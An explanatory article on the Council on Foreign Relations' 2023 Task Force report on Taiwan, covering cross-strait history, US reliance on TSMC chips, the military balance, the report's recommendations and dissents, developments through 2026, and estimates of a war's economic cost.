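# The 2023 CFR Task Force Report on Taiwan and US Dependence on Taiwanese Chips

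## Taiwan's status, its chip industry and how the report came about (to June 2023)

In June 2023 an Independent Task Force sponsored by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American membership organisation and think tank, published a report on the danger of a war over Taiwan and what the United States should do to prevent one. Most of the Task Force's 17 members were former officials, retired military officers or scholars. The report, *U.S.-Taiwan Relations in a New Era* (Gordon, Mullen and Sacks, 2023), sets out the Task Force's conclusions on China's intentions, the military balance, the likely damage from a war and American reliance on chips made in Taiwan.

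### A status left open

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people, some 100 miles off the Chinese coast. It has its own army and passports and, since 1996, a directly elected president. Only about a dozen countries had formal diplomatic relations with it in 2023. The People's Republic of China has never governed the island but claims it as Chinese territory.

The dispute over Taiwan's status dates from the Chinese Civil War. In 1949 Mao Zedong's Communists won on the mainland and founded the People's Republic. Chiang Kai-shek took his defeated government, the Republic of China, to Taiwan, which it had administered since Japan's surrender in 1945. Both governments held that there was one China, which included Taiwan, and each claimed to be its rightful government. The people of Taiwan had no say in this because they lived under martial law until 1987.

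The United States at first expected Mao to take the island and did not plan to stop him. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait and declared that Taiwan's future status was still undecided, which remains the American position. In 1954 the United States signed a mutual defence treaty with Chiang's government.

By the early 1970s President Richard Nixon wanted China as a partner against the Soviet Union, but Taiwan's status was an obstacle. The two sides got around it in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. "Recognises" would have meant accepting that position rather than just noting that somebody held it. In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations on 1 January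 1979, the United States recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China but again only acknowledged the claim to Taiwan.

Nixon had been much less careful in private. He told Premier Zhou Enlai in 1972 that Taiwan was part of China and that he would try to stop his officials from calling its status undetermined. The distinction therefore rests on the published texts, whose wording American officials have guarded ever since. David Sacks, the CFR research fellow who drafted the Task Force's report, said at its launch that the policy "wasn't created to be intelligible", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *U.S.-Taiwan Relations in a New Era*.

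Under the 1979 settlement, Taiwan lost its embassy in Washington, its defence treaty and the American troops on the island. Congress resented being left out of the negotiations and passed the Taiwan Relations Act the same year. The Act makes it US policy to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against it. A boycott or embargo counts as a threat to the peace of the Western Pacific, as an attack would. An unofficial body, the American Institute in Taiwan, handles relations in place of an embassy. The Act does not commit the United States to fight for Taiwan and leaves open whether it would.

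In 1982, the United States told China in a third communiqué that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. That year, in the Six Assurances, it privately told Taiwan that it had not agreed to a date for ending the sales. President Ronald Reagan wrote in an internal memorandum that any reduction depended on China continuing to act peacefully, a reading that China never accepted. The three communiqués, the Act and the assurances make up what American officials call the One China policy. The policy differs from Beijing's One China *principle*, which holds that Taiwan is part of China and that the question is not negotiable.

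People often confuse this with strategic ambiguity, the separate American practice of not saying whether the United States would go to war for Taiwan. Its defenders expect it to deter Beijing from attacking, since American forces might intervene, and to discourage Taipei from provoking an attack by declaring independence, since they might not. Presidents have sometimes departed from this practice. George W. Bush said in 2001 that the United States had an obligation to defend Taiwan, and his administration quickly explained that nothing had changed. Joe Biden said on four occasions that the United States would defend the island. His aides then denied any break with the standard policy, as the host recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-Taiwan Relations*, a podcast with the Task Force's two chairs. The Task Force could not agree on the alternative, "strategic clarity",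 which would mean promising in advance to fight.

### Design, fabrication, packaging

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. The most advanced chips hold billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Making a chip takes three stages. In design, engineers work out the circuits. In fabrication, a factory called a fab builds those circuits onto a wafer, a silicon disc that holds many chips. In packaging, a plant cuts up the wafer and encloses each chip in a casing that connects it to the rest of a device. Testing usually accompanies packaging.

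A single company can handle every stage of chipmaking, but design mainly requires skilled people and software, while fabrication requires enormous sums of money. In late 2022 the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) put its planned investment in two Arizona fabs at $40 billion. Few firms that design chips could pay for a plant like that or keep it busy with their own orders. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies have designed, which spares them the cost of a fab, and it keeps its own fabs busy by combining orders from many customers. Apple, for instance, designs the processors for its phones and TSMC makes them.

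The result was a supply chain that spanned several countries. Gordon and colleagues write that chips are typically designed in the United States, fabricated in Taiwan, tested and packaged in Southeast Asia, and then assembled into finished products in China or another manufacturing hub. Each place specialized in what it did best, which made goods cheaper for consumers.

TSMC, the world's largest foundry, made most leading-edge chips, which come from the newest manufacturing processes and include the processors used for AI. These chips are the hardest to make, and specialisation only partly explains why their production is concentrated in Taiwan. The Task Force also pointed to conditions that other countries would struggle to copy. Hundreds of suppliers of critical inputs are a short drive from TSMC's plants, and the company keeps its research and development in Taiwan. Running a fab also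 takes so much practical experience that the Task Force expected the Arizona plants to need engineers flying back and forth from Taiwan.

China's record supports the point about experience. Its government gave the two largest state-owned chip firms support worth more than 30 percent of their annual revenue, and former TSMC executives ran both, but neither became a serious rival to TSMC. These factors explain why production stays in Taiwan more than why it went there. Taiwan's fabs also depend on equipment and technology from the United States and its allies.

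Over the same period, the US share of world chip fabrication fell. American fabs produced 37 percent of the world's chips in 1990 and 13 percent in 2010, according to Gordon and colleagues, who took the figures from *Chip War*, a 2022 history of the industry by Chris Miller. These figures cover chips of every kind, old and new, and American output could still have grown if other countries' output grew faster. US companies still designed the world's leading chips and built some of the specialised tools for making them, but the country had no capacity to manufacture such chips itself and relied on Taiwan and, to a far smaller extent, South Korea.

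### What changed in 2022

The diplomatic arrangement had been weakening for some time. In a long-running Taiwanese survey, the share of people who called themselves only "Taiwanese" rose from 18 percent in 1992 to nearly 64 percent three decades later. China offered Taiwan "One Country, Two Systems", under which it had also promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy. After the police put down mass protests in Hong Kong in 2019 and Beijing imposed a national security law there the next year, few people in Taiwan took the offer seriously.

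In February 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine. The Task Force saw this as proof that an authoritarian leader with few constraints at home would accept heavy economic losses to take territory. The invasion also made it harder for people in Washington and Taipei to treat an attack on Taiwan as a remote possibility. Susan Gordon, one of the chairs, said at the Council on Foreign Relations launch that "had Ukraine not happened, we might be having a different conversation".

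In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), responded with major exercises. The PLA fired ballistic missiles around Taiwan, at least one of which flew over the island, and kept warships closer to the coast than before. It also stopped respecting the median line, an unofficial boundary down the Taiwan Strait that had helped the two sides avoid incidents for decades. Beijing banned imports of more than 2,000 Taiwanese agricultural products.

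Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone on 268 days in 2022. Taiwan unilaterally declared this zone, in which aircraft must identify themselves. It extends well beyond Taiwan's airspace, so aircraft can enter the zone without entering that airspace. The Task Force was worried by how routine Chinese operations had become. If Chinese ships and planes operate close to Taiwan nearly every day, Taiwan's military has less warning of an attack and could mistake the start of a war for another exercise.

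In February 2023 William Burns, the director of the CIA, said the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi Jinping had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the PLA's centenary. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, had pointed to the same year. The intelligence behind Burns's claim stayed secret, so the public could not check it.

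Paul Heer, a Task Force member who was the US government's senior intelligence analyst for East Asia until 2015, said in The China Project's *The CFR Taiwan task force report* that the group quickly agreed that an order to be ready, even taken at face value, is not a decision to invade. The members understood 2027 as the date by which China wanted to be capable of invading. Their report also called it a mistake to plan around any single year, because Xi might use force earlier if he felt events were slipping out of his control, whether or not the PLA was fully prepared.

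### The Task Force

Gordon had been the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from 2017 to 2019. Her co-chair, Admiral Michael Mullen, was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest post in the US military, from 2007 to 2011. Mullen said at the launch that in those four years he "didn't spend a minute on Taiwan", because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took up his attention. Sacks directed the project.

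All three were among the task force's 17 members. The others included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Donald Trump; Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under Barack Obama; Harry Harris, a former commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific; and Douglas Paal, who had run the American Institute in Taiwan. Another member, Kevin Brown, headed the supply chain at Dell, which buys chips in bulk. The group had a lot of military and intelligence experience but less experience of Taiwan. Margaret Lewis, a law professor and member who had lived in Taiwan for three of the previous six years, told The China Project that the report was "D.C.-centric", though she thought this reasonable in a document about US policy.

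Sacks said the members worked on the report for more than six months, and CFR's staff said the whole project took nearly a year. The members met privately, some in person and some by video, and commented on successive drafts between meetings. Lewis recalled that the history chapter was relatively easy and that strategic ambiguity took far more effort. In early 2023 Gordon and Harris led a research trip to Taiwan, where the delegation met officials from the National Security Council and four ministries and heard from the leadership of the Kuomintang, the main opposition party.

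CFR takes no position on its Task Forces' conclusions. Members who sign endorse the report's "general policy thrust" but may disagree with particular points, so any single sentence may not reflect the views of all 17. They may also add a separate or dissenting statement, and seven did. A member who rejected the whole thrust of the final draft could withdraw, though Heer could not recall anyone doing so. Nine observers, two of them military officers, joined the discussions but were not asked to sign.

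Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, was also a member. He gave opening remarks at one of the meetings and detailed comments on several drafts. The report cites his book for the fall in the American share of chip production and for the claim that Apple's most advanced chips can come only from a single building in Taiwan. He brought expertise on chips to the group, but his involvement also means that the book is not independent confirmation of what the report says about them.

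The report came out on 20 June 2023. NPR Illinois (2023) reported that day that Secretary of State Antony Blinken had just restated that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence and opposed changes to the status quo by either side. The Task Force's central judgement was that this status quo was under growing strain and that deterrence in the Taiwan Strait was "steadily eroding" and at risk of failing. It held that China had not yet decided to use force and that war was not inevitable. But unless the United States urgently strengthened deterrence, it warned, a conflict would become more likely, as would a global depression and the loss of chips that no other country could replace for years.

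## Deterring an attack: the report's advice, the dissents and what followed

Gordon and colleagues based their warning that deterrence was eroding on their assessment of the PLA's capabilities. They wrote that the PLA could not yet invade and seize Taiwan if the United States intervened, but they expected it to be able to by the end of the decade unless Taiwan transformed its military and the Pentagon gave the problem sustained attention. They thought the PLA could probably take the island already if the United States stayed out.

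### The military balance

Landing an army on Taiwan would be one of the hardest operations in military history. The strait is calm enough for an invasion only a few months of the year, and few beaches suit a large landing. Beyond the beaches, an invader would face mountains and ten cities that hold nearly 90 percent of the population. Mullen said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that an attacker typically needs about three times the defender's numbers.

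Experts disagreed about how close the PLA was to being able to invade Taiwan. A study organised by the National Defense University concluded that China lacked the aircraft, ships and logistics for an invasion. A former senior official of the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the PLA had probably already reached an initial capability. China had few landing ships and no plans to build many more, which some observers took as a lack of serious intent. But the PLA had practised with civilian ships, and China's merchant fleet is enormous.

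Taiwan could no longer make up for small numbers with better equipment. China had more than 1,900 fighter aircraft to Taiwan's 300, 71 submarines to Taiwan's two, and a military budget over twelve times as large. American forces still had the edge in submarine warfare and stealth aircraft, but they would have to fight far from home. The United States had only two air bases from which its fighters could operate over Taiwan without refuelling, while China had 39. Both American bases are on Okinawa, within reach of Chinese missiles, and Japan might refuse to let them be used if China had not attacked Japanese or American territory. The Task Force took the base count from a 2015 RAND Corporation study, and it leaves out aircraft carriers, long-range bombers and submarines.

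Ammunition was another weakness. The United States could run out of long-range precision-guided munitions in less than a week, according to a 2023 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the Task Force cited. Ships and aircraft would use these munitions to hit an invasion fleet from a safer distance.

Taiwan was short of weapons too. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2022 that the United States had yet to deliver $19 billion of arms it had committed to sell to the island. The backlog included Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and Javelin anti-tank missiles. The United States had sent Ukraine so many of both that it would need 13 years to replace the Stingers and five to replace the Javelins, and it put restocking its own supplies ahead of deliveries to Taiwan.

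These figures do not show that the United States would lose, and another study the Task Force cited found that it could win, though with enormous losses. The forecast for the end of the decade is hard to check because it is conditional. If China still cannot invade by then, the Task Force may have been wrong, or Taiwan and the Pentagon may have done what it asked.

### Why the Ukraine model would fail

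After February 2022 the United States helped Ukraine with weapons, intelligence and sanctions on Russia, but it did not fight. The Task Force argued that the same approach would fail in Taiwan. Ukraine's neighbours can send supplies overland throughout a war, but Chinese ships and missiles could cut Taiwan off, so it would have to fight with whatever it had on the first day. The United States had also trained Ukrainian forces for nearly eight years before the full-scale invasion, and had not begun anything similar with Taiwan. Without American forces, Taiwan's military probably could not resist an invasion.

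The prospect of indirect aid had also failed to deter Vladimir Putin from invading Ukraine. Biden had refused to fight Russia directly because a war between nuclear powers could become a third world war. Xi might hope that nuclear threats would also keep the Americans out of Taiwan. China had about 400 operational warheads in 2022, and the Pentagon expected it to have 1,500 by 2035. The Task Force therefore wanted the Pentagon to make preparing for direct intervention its top priority. It also wanted US officials to say publicly that the United States had more at stake in Taiwan than in Ukraine.

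### The recommendations

The Task Force's main military proposal was to make a war over Taiwan the Pentagon's pacing scenario, the possible war it uses to judge its forces and spending. The US defence budget was larger than China's, but it had to cover commitments around the world, while China could prepare mostly for one war near its own coast. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon official responsible for the Indo-Pacific, had called Taiwan the pacing scenario in 2021, but the 2022 National Defense Strategy left the phrase out. The Task Force wanted the Pentagon to spend its money on weapons such as long-range anti-ship missiles, submarines and stealth bombers. It also wanted American forces to spread out across Japan's western islands and the Philippines, which would make them harder for China to destroy.

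Arms sales had dominated relations with Taiwan's military, and the Task Force thought training now mattered as much. Taiwan's exercises were largely scripted, and its junior officers had no authority to make decisions in battle. Taiwanese and American forces would have had to fight separately because they could not operate together. The Task Force proposed bringing more and larger Taiwanese units to the United States to train. This would be less provocative than sending American troops to Taiwan and would give Chinese intelligence less to observe.

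The Task Force also wanted Taiwan to buy many cheap, mobile weapons, such as truck-mounted anti-ship missiles, in place of some of its fighter jets, tanks and large warships. Some influential people in Taiwan disagreed because they thought China was more likely to use coercion or a blockade than to invade, and that jets and warships were better suited to countering those. The right mix of weapons depends on which attack Taiwan expects. The Task Force gave priority to an invasion, which would end Taiwan's self-government fastest.

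American plans also depended on allies who had promised little. Japan hosts 54,000 US troops, and its leaders had begun to speak of Taiwan's security as their own concern. But its constitution limits the use of force to self-defence, and the Task Force suspected that Japan did not want to be clearer about its intentions than the United States was. In Australia, 51 percent of people supported using the country's forces if the United States intervened. The Philippines had just opened four more sites to American troops, but its foreign secretary ruled out storing weapons there for the defence of Taiwan. The Task Force wanted all three countries to say more clearly what they would do, in private if necessary, so that commanders could divide up the work in advance.

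When the Task Force wrote of a "wartime footing" for the defence industry, it meant mainly long contracts and spare capacity. Companies will not open new production lines without orders that last for years. Only one firm made the rocket motor for the Javelin. Ukraine was firing at least 60,000 artillery shells a month, while the United States hoped to make 40,000 a month by spring 2025.

The Task Force also proposed that the United States and Taiwan jointly study how long the island could hold out. Taiwan imported 98 percent of its energy, produced about a third of its food and relied on 14 undersea cables for its internet. American forces would take time to arrive, and would be too late if Taiwan ran out of fuel or missiles first. A second study would list the early signs of an attack, so that the United States could publicise them as it had before the invasion of Ukraine.

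The Task Force wanted the United States to keep its One China policy but to tell Beijing plainly that the policy depended on China not using force. It advised against gestures that anger China without making Taiwan safer. President Lee Teng-hui's visit to the United States in 1995 and Pelosi's to Taipei in 2022 had both led China to fire missiles near the island. Quiet military cooperation and trade talks had drawn much milder reactions. The Task Force made an exception for times when China seemed about to attack, because a prominent visit might then help deter it.

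The report also proposed regular high-level talks with Beijing, crisis hotlines, new international forums open to Taiwan and more student exchanges. It recommended that the secretary of state give a speech on why Taiwan mattered. In a recent poll, only 40 percent of Americans supported direct military intervention to defend Taiwan.

### Biden's words as a baseline

The members split over strategic clarity, meaning an explicit US promise to defend Taiwan. Supporters argued that uncertainty would not deter a stronger China, and that Taiwan was unlikely to declare independence even with such a promise. Opponents feared that a promise to fight could provoke the crisis it was supposed to prevent, or encourage Taiwan to neglect its own defence. Both sides agreed that it was more urgent for the United States to show that it had the means and the will to intervene. As a compromise, they said that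 later presidents should not walk back Biden's four statements that the United States would defend Taiwan, and should treat them as "the new baseline for U.S. declaratory policy".

This is hard to distinguish from a promise. *How a reckless report could increase the chance of a crisis*, in Responsible Statecraft, objected that the Task Force had endorsed strategic clarity "in substance", and the wording supports that reading. A defender could reply that Biden's aides denied any change of policy each time, so the baseline includes the denials. But the aides had been taking Biden's words back, and the Task Force asked future presidents not to do that.

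Two members rejected the passage in separate statements. Margaret Lewis agreed that the United States needed the capacity and will to defend Taiwan, but she objected that Biden had spoken as if it had the same kind of obligation to Taiwan that it has by treaty to Japan and South Korea.

### Reassurance or firmness

Seven members signed five separate statements, and their disagreement is mostly about why China puts pressure on Taiwan. If Beijing acts because it fears losing the chance of peaceful unification, American support for the island can increase the danger of an attack unless Washington also reassures Beijing. But that reassurance increases the danger if Beijing is acting because it sees weakness.

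Paul Heer took the first view. He called Taiwan primarily a political problem and wrote that Beijing had often been reacting to steps by Washington and Taipei that weakened the One China policy. Daniel Russel, a former assistant secretary of state, argued in a statement joined by Douglas Paal that deterrence has to convince China both that an attack would fail and that it does not need to attack now. A Chinese leader who believes that peaceful unification is still possible has a reason to wait.

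Russel and Paal also saw a contradiction in the report. Under the One China policy, the United States accepts any settlement that the two sides reach peacefully. If it must, for military reasons, prevent China from controlling Taiwan, it cannot accept even peaceful unification. The Task Force advised telling Beijing that the United States did not seek Taiwan's permanent separation, but China has little reason to believe this if it has read the passages stressing the island's military value.

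Patricia Kim, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, saw no factual basis for the claim that the risk of war would rise as Xi neared the end of his tenure and turned to nationalism for legitimacy. The headline finding states this without qualification, though the discussion beneath it includes the caveat that "windows into Xi's thinking are far from clear". Kim also wanted Taiwan to be described as *a* pacing scenario rather than *the* pacing scenario, because some American politicians were already using China as an argument for neglecting Russia. Lewis, besides objecting to the baseline, disliked the report's "dominant military thrust" and wanted it to mention human rights as well as democracy.

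Ivan Kanapathy, a former White House official, and Matt Pottinger argued the opposite. They wrote that Beijing "cannot be reassured because it is not really seeking reassurance". They pointed out that the United States had sold Taiwan no new weapons platforms or munitions for 70 months from 2010, and that China had responded with more pressure. The timing does not fit well, because that period ended around the start of 2016, and the Task Force itself says China broke off contact with Taipei that year because President Tsai Ing-wen would not endorse its formula on one China.

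Their better example is from April 2023, when China announced missile tests that would have closed air routes near Taiwan for 18 hours over three days. Taiwan, Japan and others objected, and China cut the closure to 27 minutes. This shows China giving way over a limited disruption, but it is weaker evidence of how China would behave if it thought it was losing Taiwan for good.

Responsible Statecraft sided with the first group and accused the Task Force of describing Chinese pressure in detail while passing over what Washington and Taipei had done. Much of this is fair, since nearly all the report's detailed proposals concern strength, and the one change it proposes to the One China policy, making it openly conditional, is a warning to Beijing.

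But the critic overstated the case in two places. The Task Force also called for regular talks and hotlines with Beijing, so it offered more than a repeated slogan. To argue for Taiwan's military value, it cited both Ratner's testimony to Congress and a *Foreign Affairs* article on what China could do with submarines and sensors based on the island.

### From 2023 to 2026

The Pentagon went further than the Task Force had asked, at least on paper. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's interim guidance, which the Washington Post obtained, made preventing a seizure of Taiwan the "sole pacing scenario" abroad, the kind of exclusive focus that Kim had warned against. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 did not mention Taiwan by name, although it called for a strong defence along the island chain that includes Taiwan. Ratner is now vice-chair of the Global Taiwan Institute's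 new *US-Taiwan Task Force (2026-2027)*, which will write its own recommendations. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, chairs the task force.

Arms for Taiwan became a subject of negotiation with China. The Trump administration approved about $11 billion of weapons in December 2025, but a further $14 billion package was on hold when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. Xi expected to press for an end to the sales on the basis of the 1982 communiqué, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International as *Trump-Xi meeting could put Taiwan arms sales in focus* (2026). Finley (2026) reported in *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* that Trump told Xi such sales were routine and asked him whether China would like to buy American arms too.

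Analysts cited in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might delay the arms sale to Taiwan because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more that year. Others had already warned that Trump would be miscalculating if he used the arms package to pressure Beijing, according to The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026).

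In 1982 the United States assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. The assurance described what American negotiators had conceded at the time and did not bind later presidents, but Taiwan has relied on it ever since. The $14 billion in arms that Trump has not approved is separate from the $19 billion backlog that worried the Task Force, which consisted of weapons the United States had agreed to sell but had not yet delivered.

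Taiwan has raised its own defence spending. The Task Force put it at 2.4 percent of GDP, with a 2023 budget of $19.4 billion. In August 2026 the cabinet proposed $35.3 billion for 2027, or 3.01 percent of GDP, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet approves 2027 budget proposal, defense spending at 3.01% of GDP* (2026). Part of the increase may be due to accounting, because the government has begun to count coast guard and veterans' spending as defence.

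AsiaOne's *Taiwan proposes boosting 2027 defence spending 18% to a record high* (2026) reported that the proposed 2027 defence budget is 18 percent above the 2026 level and includes money for drones and missiles. These are closer to the cheap, numerous weapons that the Task Force favoured. Getting budgets through the legislature, where opposition parties hold the majority, can be difficult. The legislature did not pass the 2026 budget until August 2026, after a record delay of 266 days, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026). That budget included NT$63.4 billion, about $2 billion, for drones.

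Japan moved closest to the clarity the Task Force wanted from allies. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition under which Japan may use force to help an ally. China responded with economic and diplomatic pressure. Australia was more guarded. After reports in July 2025 that the Pentagon was asking Japan and Australia what they would do in a war over Taiwan, an Australian minister said his government would not commit troops in advance.

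China kept up the military pressure, with the PLA holding large exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024 and in April and December 2025. The exercises included rehearsals for blockading the island's ports. Russel and Paal had called for much more urgent preparation against a blockade.

US officials now distinguish what China may be able to do by 2027 from what it plans to do. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In March 2026 US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. The Task Force had made the same distinction in interpreting Xi's 2027 order. But if China's expectation is right, its forces will be ready about three years before the end of the decade.

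Trump did not keep Biden's baseline. When asked in February 2025 whether he would ever let China take Taiwan by force, he said he never commented on that. The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official* reports that David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, said after the September 2026 summit that Trump had not changed Taiwan policy, including the Taiwan Relations Act. Perdue's statement is compatible with Trump's refusal to comment, because the Act never promised that the United States would fight.

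Xi pressed Trump at the summit to oppose Taiwan's independence, according to Chinese state media cited in The New Indian Express' *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026). The United States usually says it "does not support" independence, which leaves the matter to Taipei and Beijing. Saying it "opposes" independence would mean taking Beijing's side.

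## What a war would cost, and whether chips protect Taiwan

The Task Force hoped that the economic cost of a war would help prevent one. It wrote that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cost the world economy $2.5 trillion a year, and that companies relying on Taiwanese chips would lose up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue. It predicted that any conflict over the island, with or without American intervention, would cause a worldwide depression.

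### Where the $2.5 trillion comes from

Both figures come from Rhodium Group, a research firm. In November 2022, the State Department was circulating the $2.5 trillion estimate among European governments, according to investingLive (2022). The firm explained its method a month later in *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*.

Rhodium imagined a blockade that stops all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world, and added up the business it would initially put at risk, expressed as an annual rate. The largest item is the $1.6 trillion in revenue that industries using Taiwanese chips could lose. Rhodium calculated this from each industry's yearly revenue, assuming the loss would be proportional to the share of its chips that TSMC makes. The total also includes $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade and $270 billion of trade between China and other countries that could stop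 because nervous banks would no longer finance it.

These items come to about $2.4 trillion, so the $1.6 trillion that the Task Force quotes separately is almost certainly the largest part of the $2.5 trillion. Adding the two together would count the $1.6 trillion twice.

Rhodium also wrote that it did "not purport to estimate GDP losses". A phone maker's revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds. The Task Force described the activity at risk as "losses", which is a stronger claim.

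The figure is too low in other ways. Rhodium left out sanctions, fighting and second-order effects, such as damage to delivery and e-commerce firms that cannot replace their equipment. It thought the second-order effects alone would probably add trillions, and called its total a minimum. Stockpiles of chips and rerouted trade would offset only part of the losses.

World output in 2022 was about $102.3 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, so $2.5 trillion is 2.4 percent of it. Even if all the activity at risk were lost, the loss would be smaller than the world economy's usual annual growth, and smaller than the fall of about 3 percent in 2020, which hardly anyone calls a depression. Economists have no agreed definition of a depression, but they usually mean a fall of around 10 percent or a slump that lasts for years. If the Task Force was right that a war would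 cause one, the effects that Rhodium excluded would have to account for the rest of the damage.

The Task Force described several of those effects without adding them up. It expected the United States to halt most trade with China, worth nearly $700 billion in 2022, whether or not American forces fought. It also expected shipping to suffer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in *Disruptions to Trade in the Taiwan Strait Would Severely Impact China's Economy* that goods worth $2.45 trillion crossed the strait in 2022. But much of this cargo could take a longer route, so the value of the goods overstates the loss.

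### Later estimates

Bloomberg Economics, the news company's research arm, has since tried to estimate the loss of GDP itself. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reported the first estimate in January 2024, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported an update in February 2026. Both estimates are for the loss in the first year.

| Published in | Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
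|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Day | Blockade | 5% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| The Day | War | 10.2% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 40% |
| Insurance Journal | Blockade | 5.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| Insurance Journal | War | 9.6% | 11% | 6.6% | 40% |

Bloomberg's estimate of the cost of a blockade is about twice Rhodium's because it includes more kinds of losses. For example, it counts the business that metal suppliers lose when a car factory stops for lack of chips. The 2026 version also assumes that the United States and China impose 50 percent tariffs on each other and that financial markets fall, but the chip shortage still accounts for most of the estimated loss.

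In the war scenario, American forces join the fighting and the cost roughly doubles again. The 2026 version assumes that trade between the United States and China stops completely, American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and ports across East Asia lose capacity. A war also hurts chip production outside Taiwan. In the 2024 version, output of smartphones and similar devices falls by 60 percent in a blockade and by 85 percent in a war. The drop is larger in a war because South Korea's chips also become hard to get.

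A war on this scale would cause a downturn deep enough to call a depression. But the Task Force also predicted a depression if the United States stayed out of the war, which Bloomberg did not model. Bloomberg thought Taiwan's defences would probably collapse quickly without American help, so such a war might be shorter and cheaper. A report by the Duke Center for International Development has separate scenarios for a blockade to which only the United States responds and one to which many countries respond.

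The length of the slump is harder to estimate. Bloomberg modelled a full year for both scenarios but thought a war would more plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end much sooner than a year. Exports could restart within months of a blockade ending if the fabs survived, but the Task Force expected that replacing fabs destroyed in a war would take years.

All these estimates depend on how well manufacturers could cope without Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg assumed they could not cope at all, so output falls in line with the supply of chips. Substitutes and stockpiles would reduce the loss. But one missing chip can stop a whole production line. If every industry that uses chips shut down, the 2026 estimate of a war's cost would rise above 15 percent of world GDP. That higher figure still excludes a Chinese ban on exporting critical minerals, the use of nuclear weapons, and attacks on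 the American or Chinese mainland.

In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned a report for its members, which found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 percent, according to a New York Times investigation. Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade is much lower, at about 3 percent. The industry report is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which assumptions account for the gap.

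*The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard 2026) gave a further Bloomberg estimate in June 2026, putting the world's loss in a war at more than 8 percent and Germany's at about 14 percent. Most of the public case for a loss near 10 percent therefore rests on one team's models, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

### The silicon shield

In 2021 President Tsai called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". The argument is that China needs the chips too much to start a war that would destroy the fabs or shut them down. China did depend on foreign chips. It imported $415 billion worth in 2022, more than it spent on foreign oil, and many of them went into phones and other goods that it exported. Its government aimed to make 70 percent of its own chips by 2025 and had put $23 billion into a national fund for the industry, but a 2021 report cited by the Task Force put the actual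 share at about 16 percent.

Gordon and colleagues accepted that this dependence makes China more cautious, but they did not accept that it would protect Taiwan. They thought Chinese leaders cared more about unification than about the economy. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack, whatever the consequences. Xi or a successor would probably do the same if he came to believe that China was permanently losing the chance of peaceful unification and that an invasion could succeed.

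But the shield is weakest in these cases. Someone who believes in it doesn't have to claim that it would stop a war over a declaration of independence, only that the likely damage would persuade a Chinese leader to wait in less desperate times. The Task Force itself called Taiwan's role in supply chains a "brake" on hostilities, so the dispute is over how much it deters China.

The Task Force's main evidence was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Angela Merkel and other European leaders had expected energy sales to restrain Putin, but he invaded anyway and counted on Europe's dependence to spare him from sanctions. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that chips are different because Russia could sell its oil and gas to other buyers, while nobody can easily replace a supplier with a near-monopoly on something essential. Their main example is ASML, the Dutch company that alone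 makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. They argue that the whole network of suppliers behind TSMC deters China. This is a good reason to think that China would lose more than Russia did, but a Chinese leader might still accept the loss, as the Task Force pointed out.

American export controls have probably weakened the shield by reducing the supply of chips that China would lose in a war. In October 2022, the United States severely restricted sales of advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. It tightened the rules a year later, then loosened them in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip one generation behind its best. Taiwan has also restricted exports to the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade keeps the peace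 only while leaders expect it to continue. If Copeland is right, each new restriction slightly weakens Beijing's reason to avoid war.

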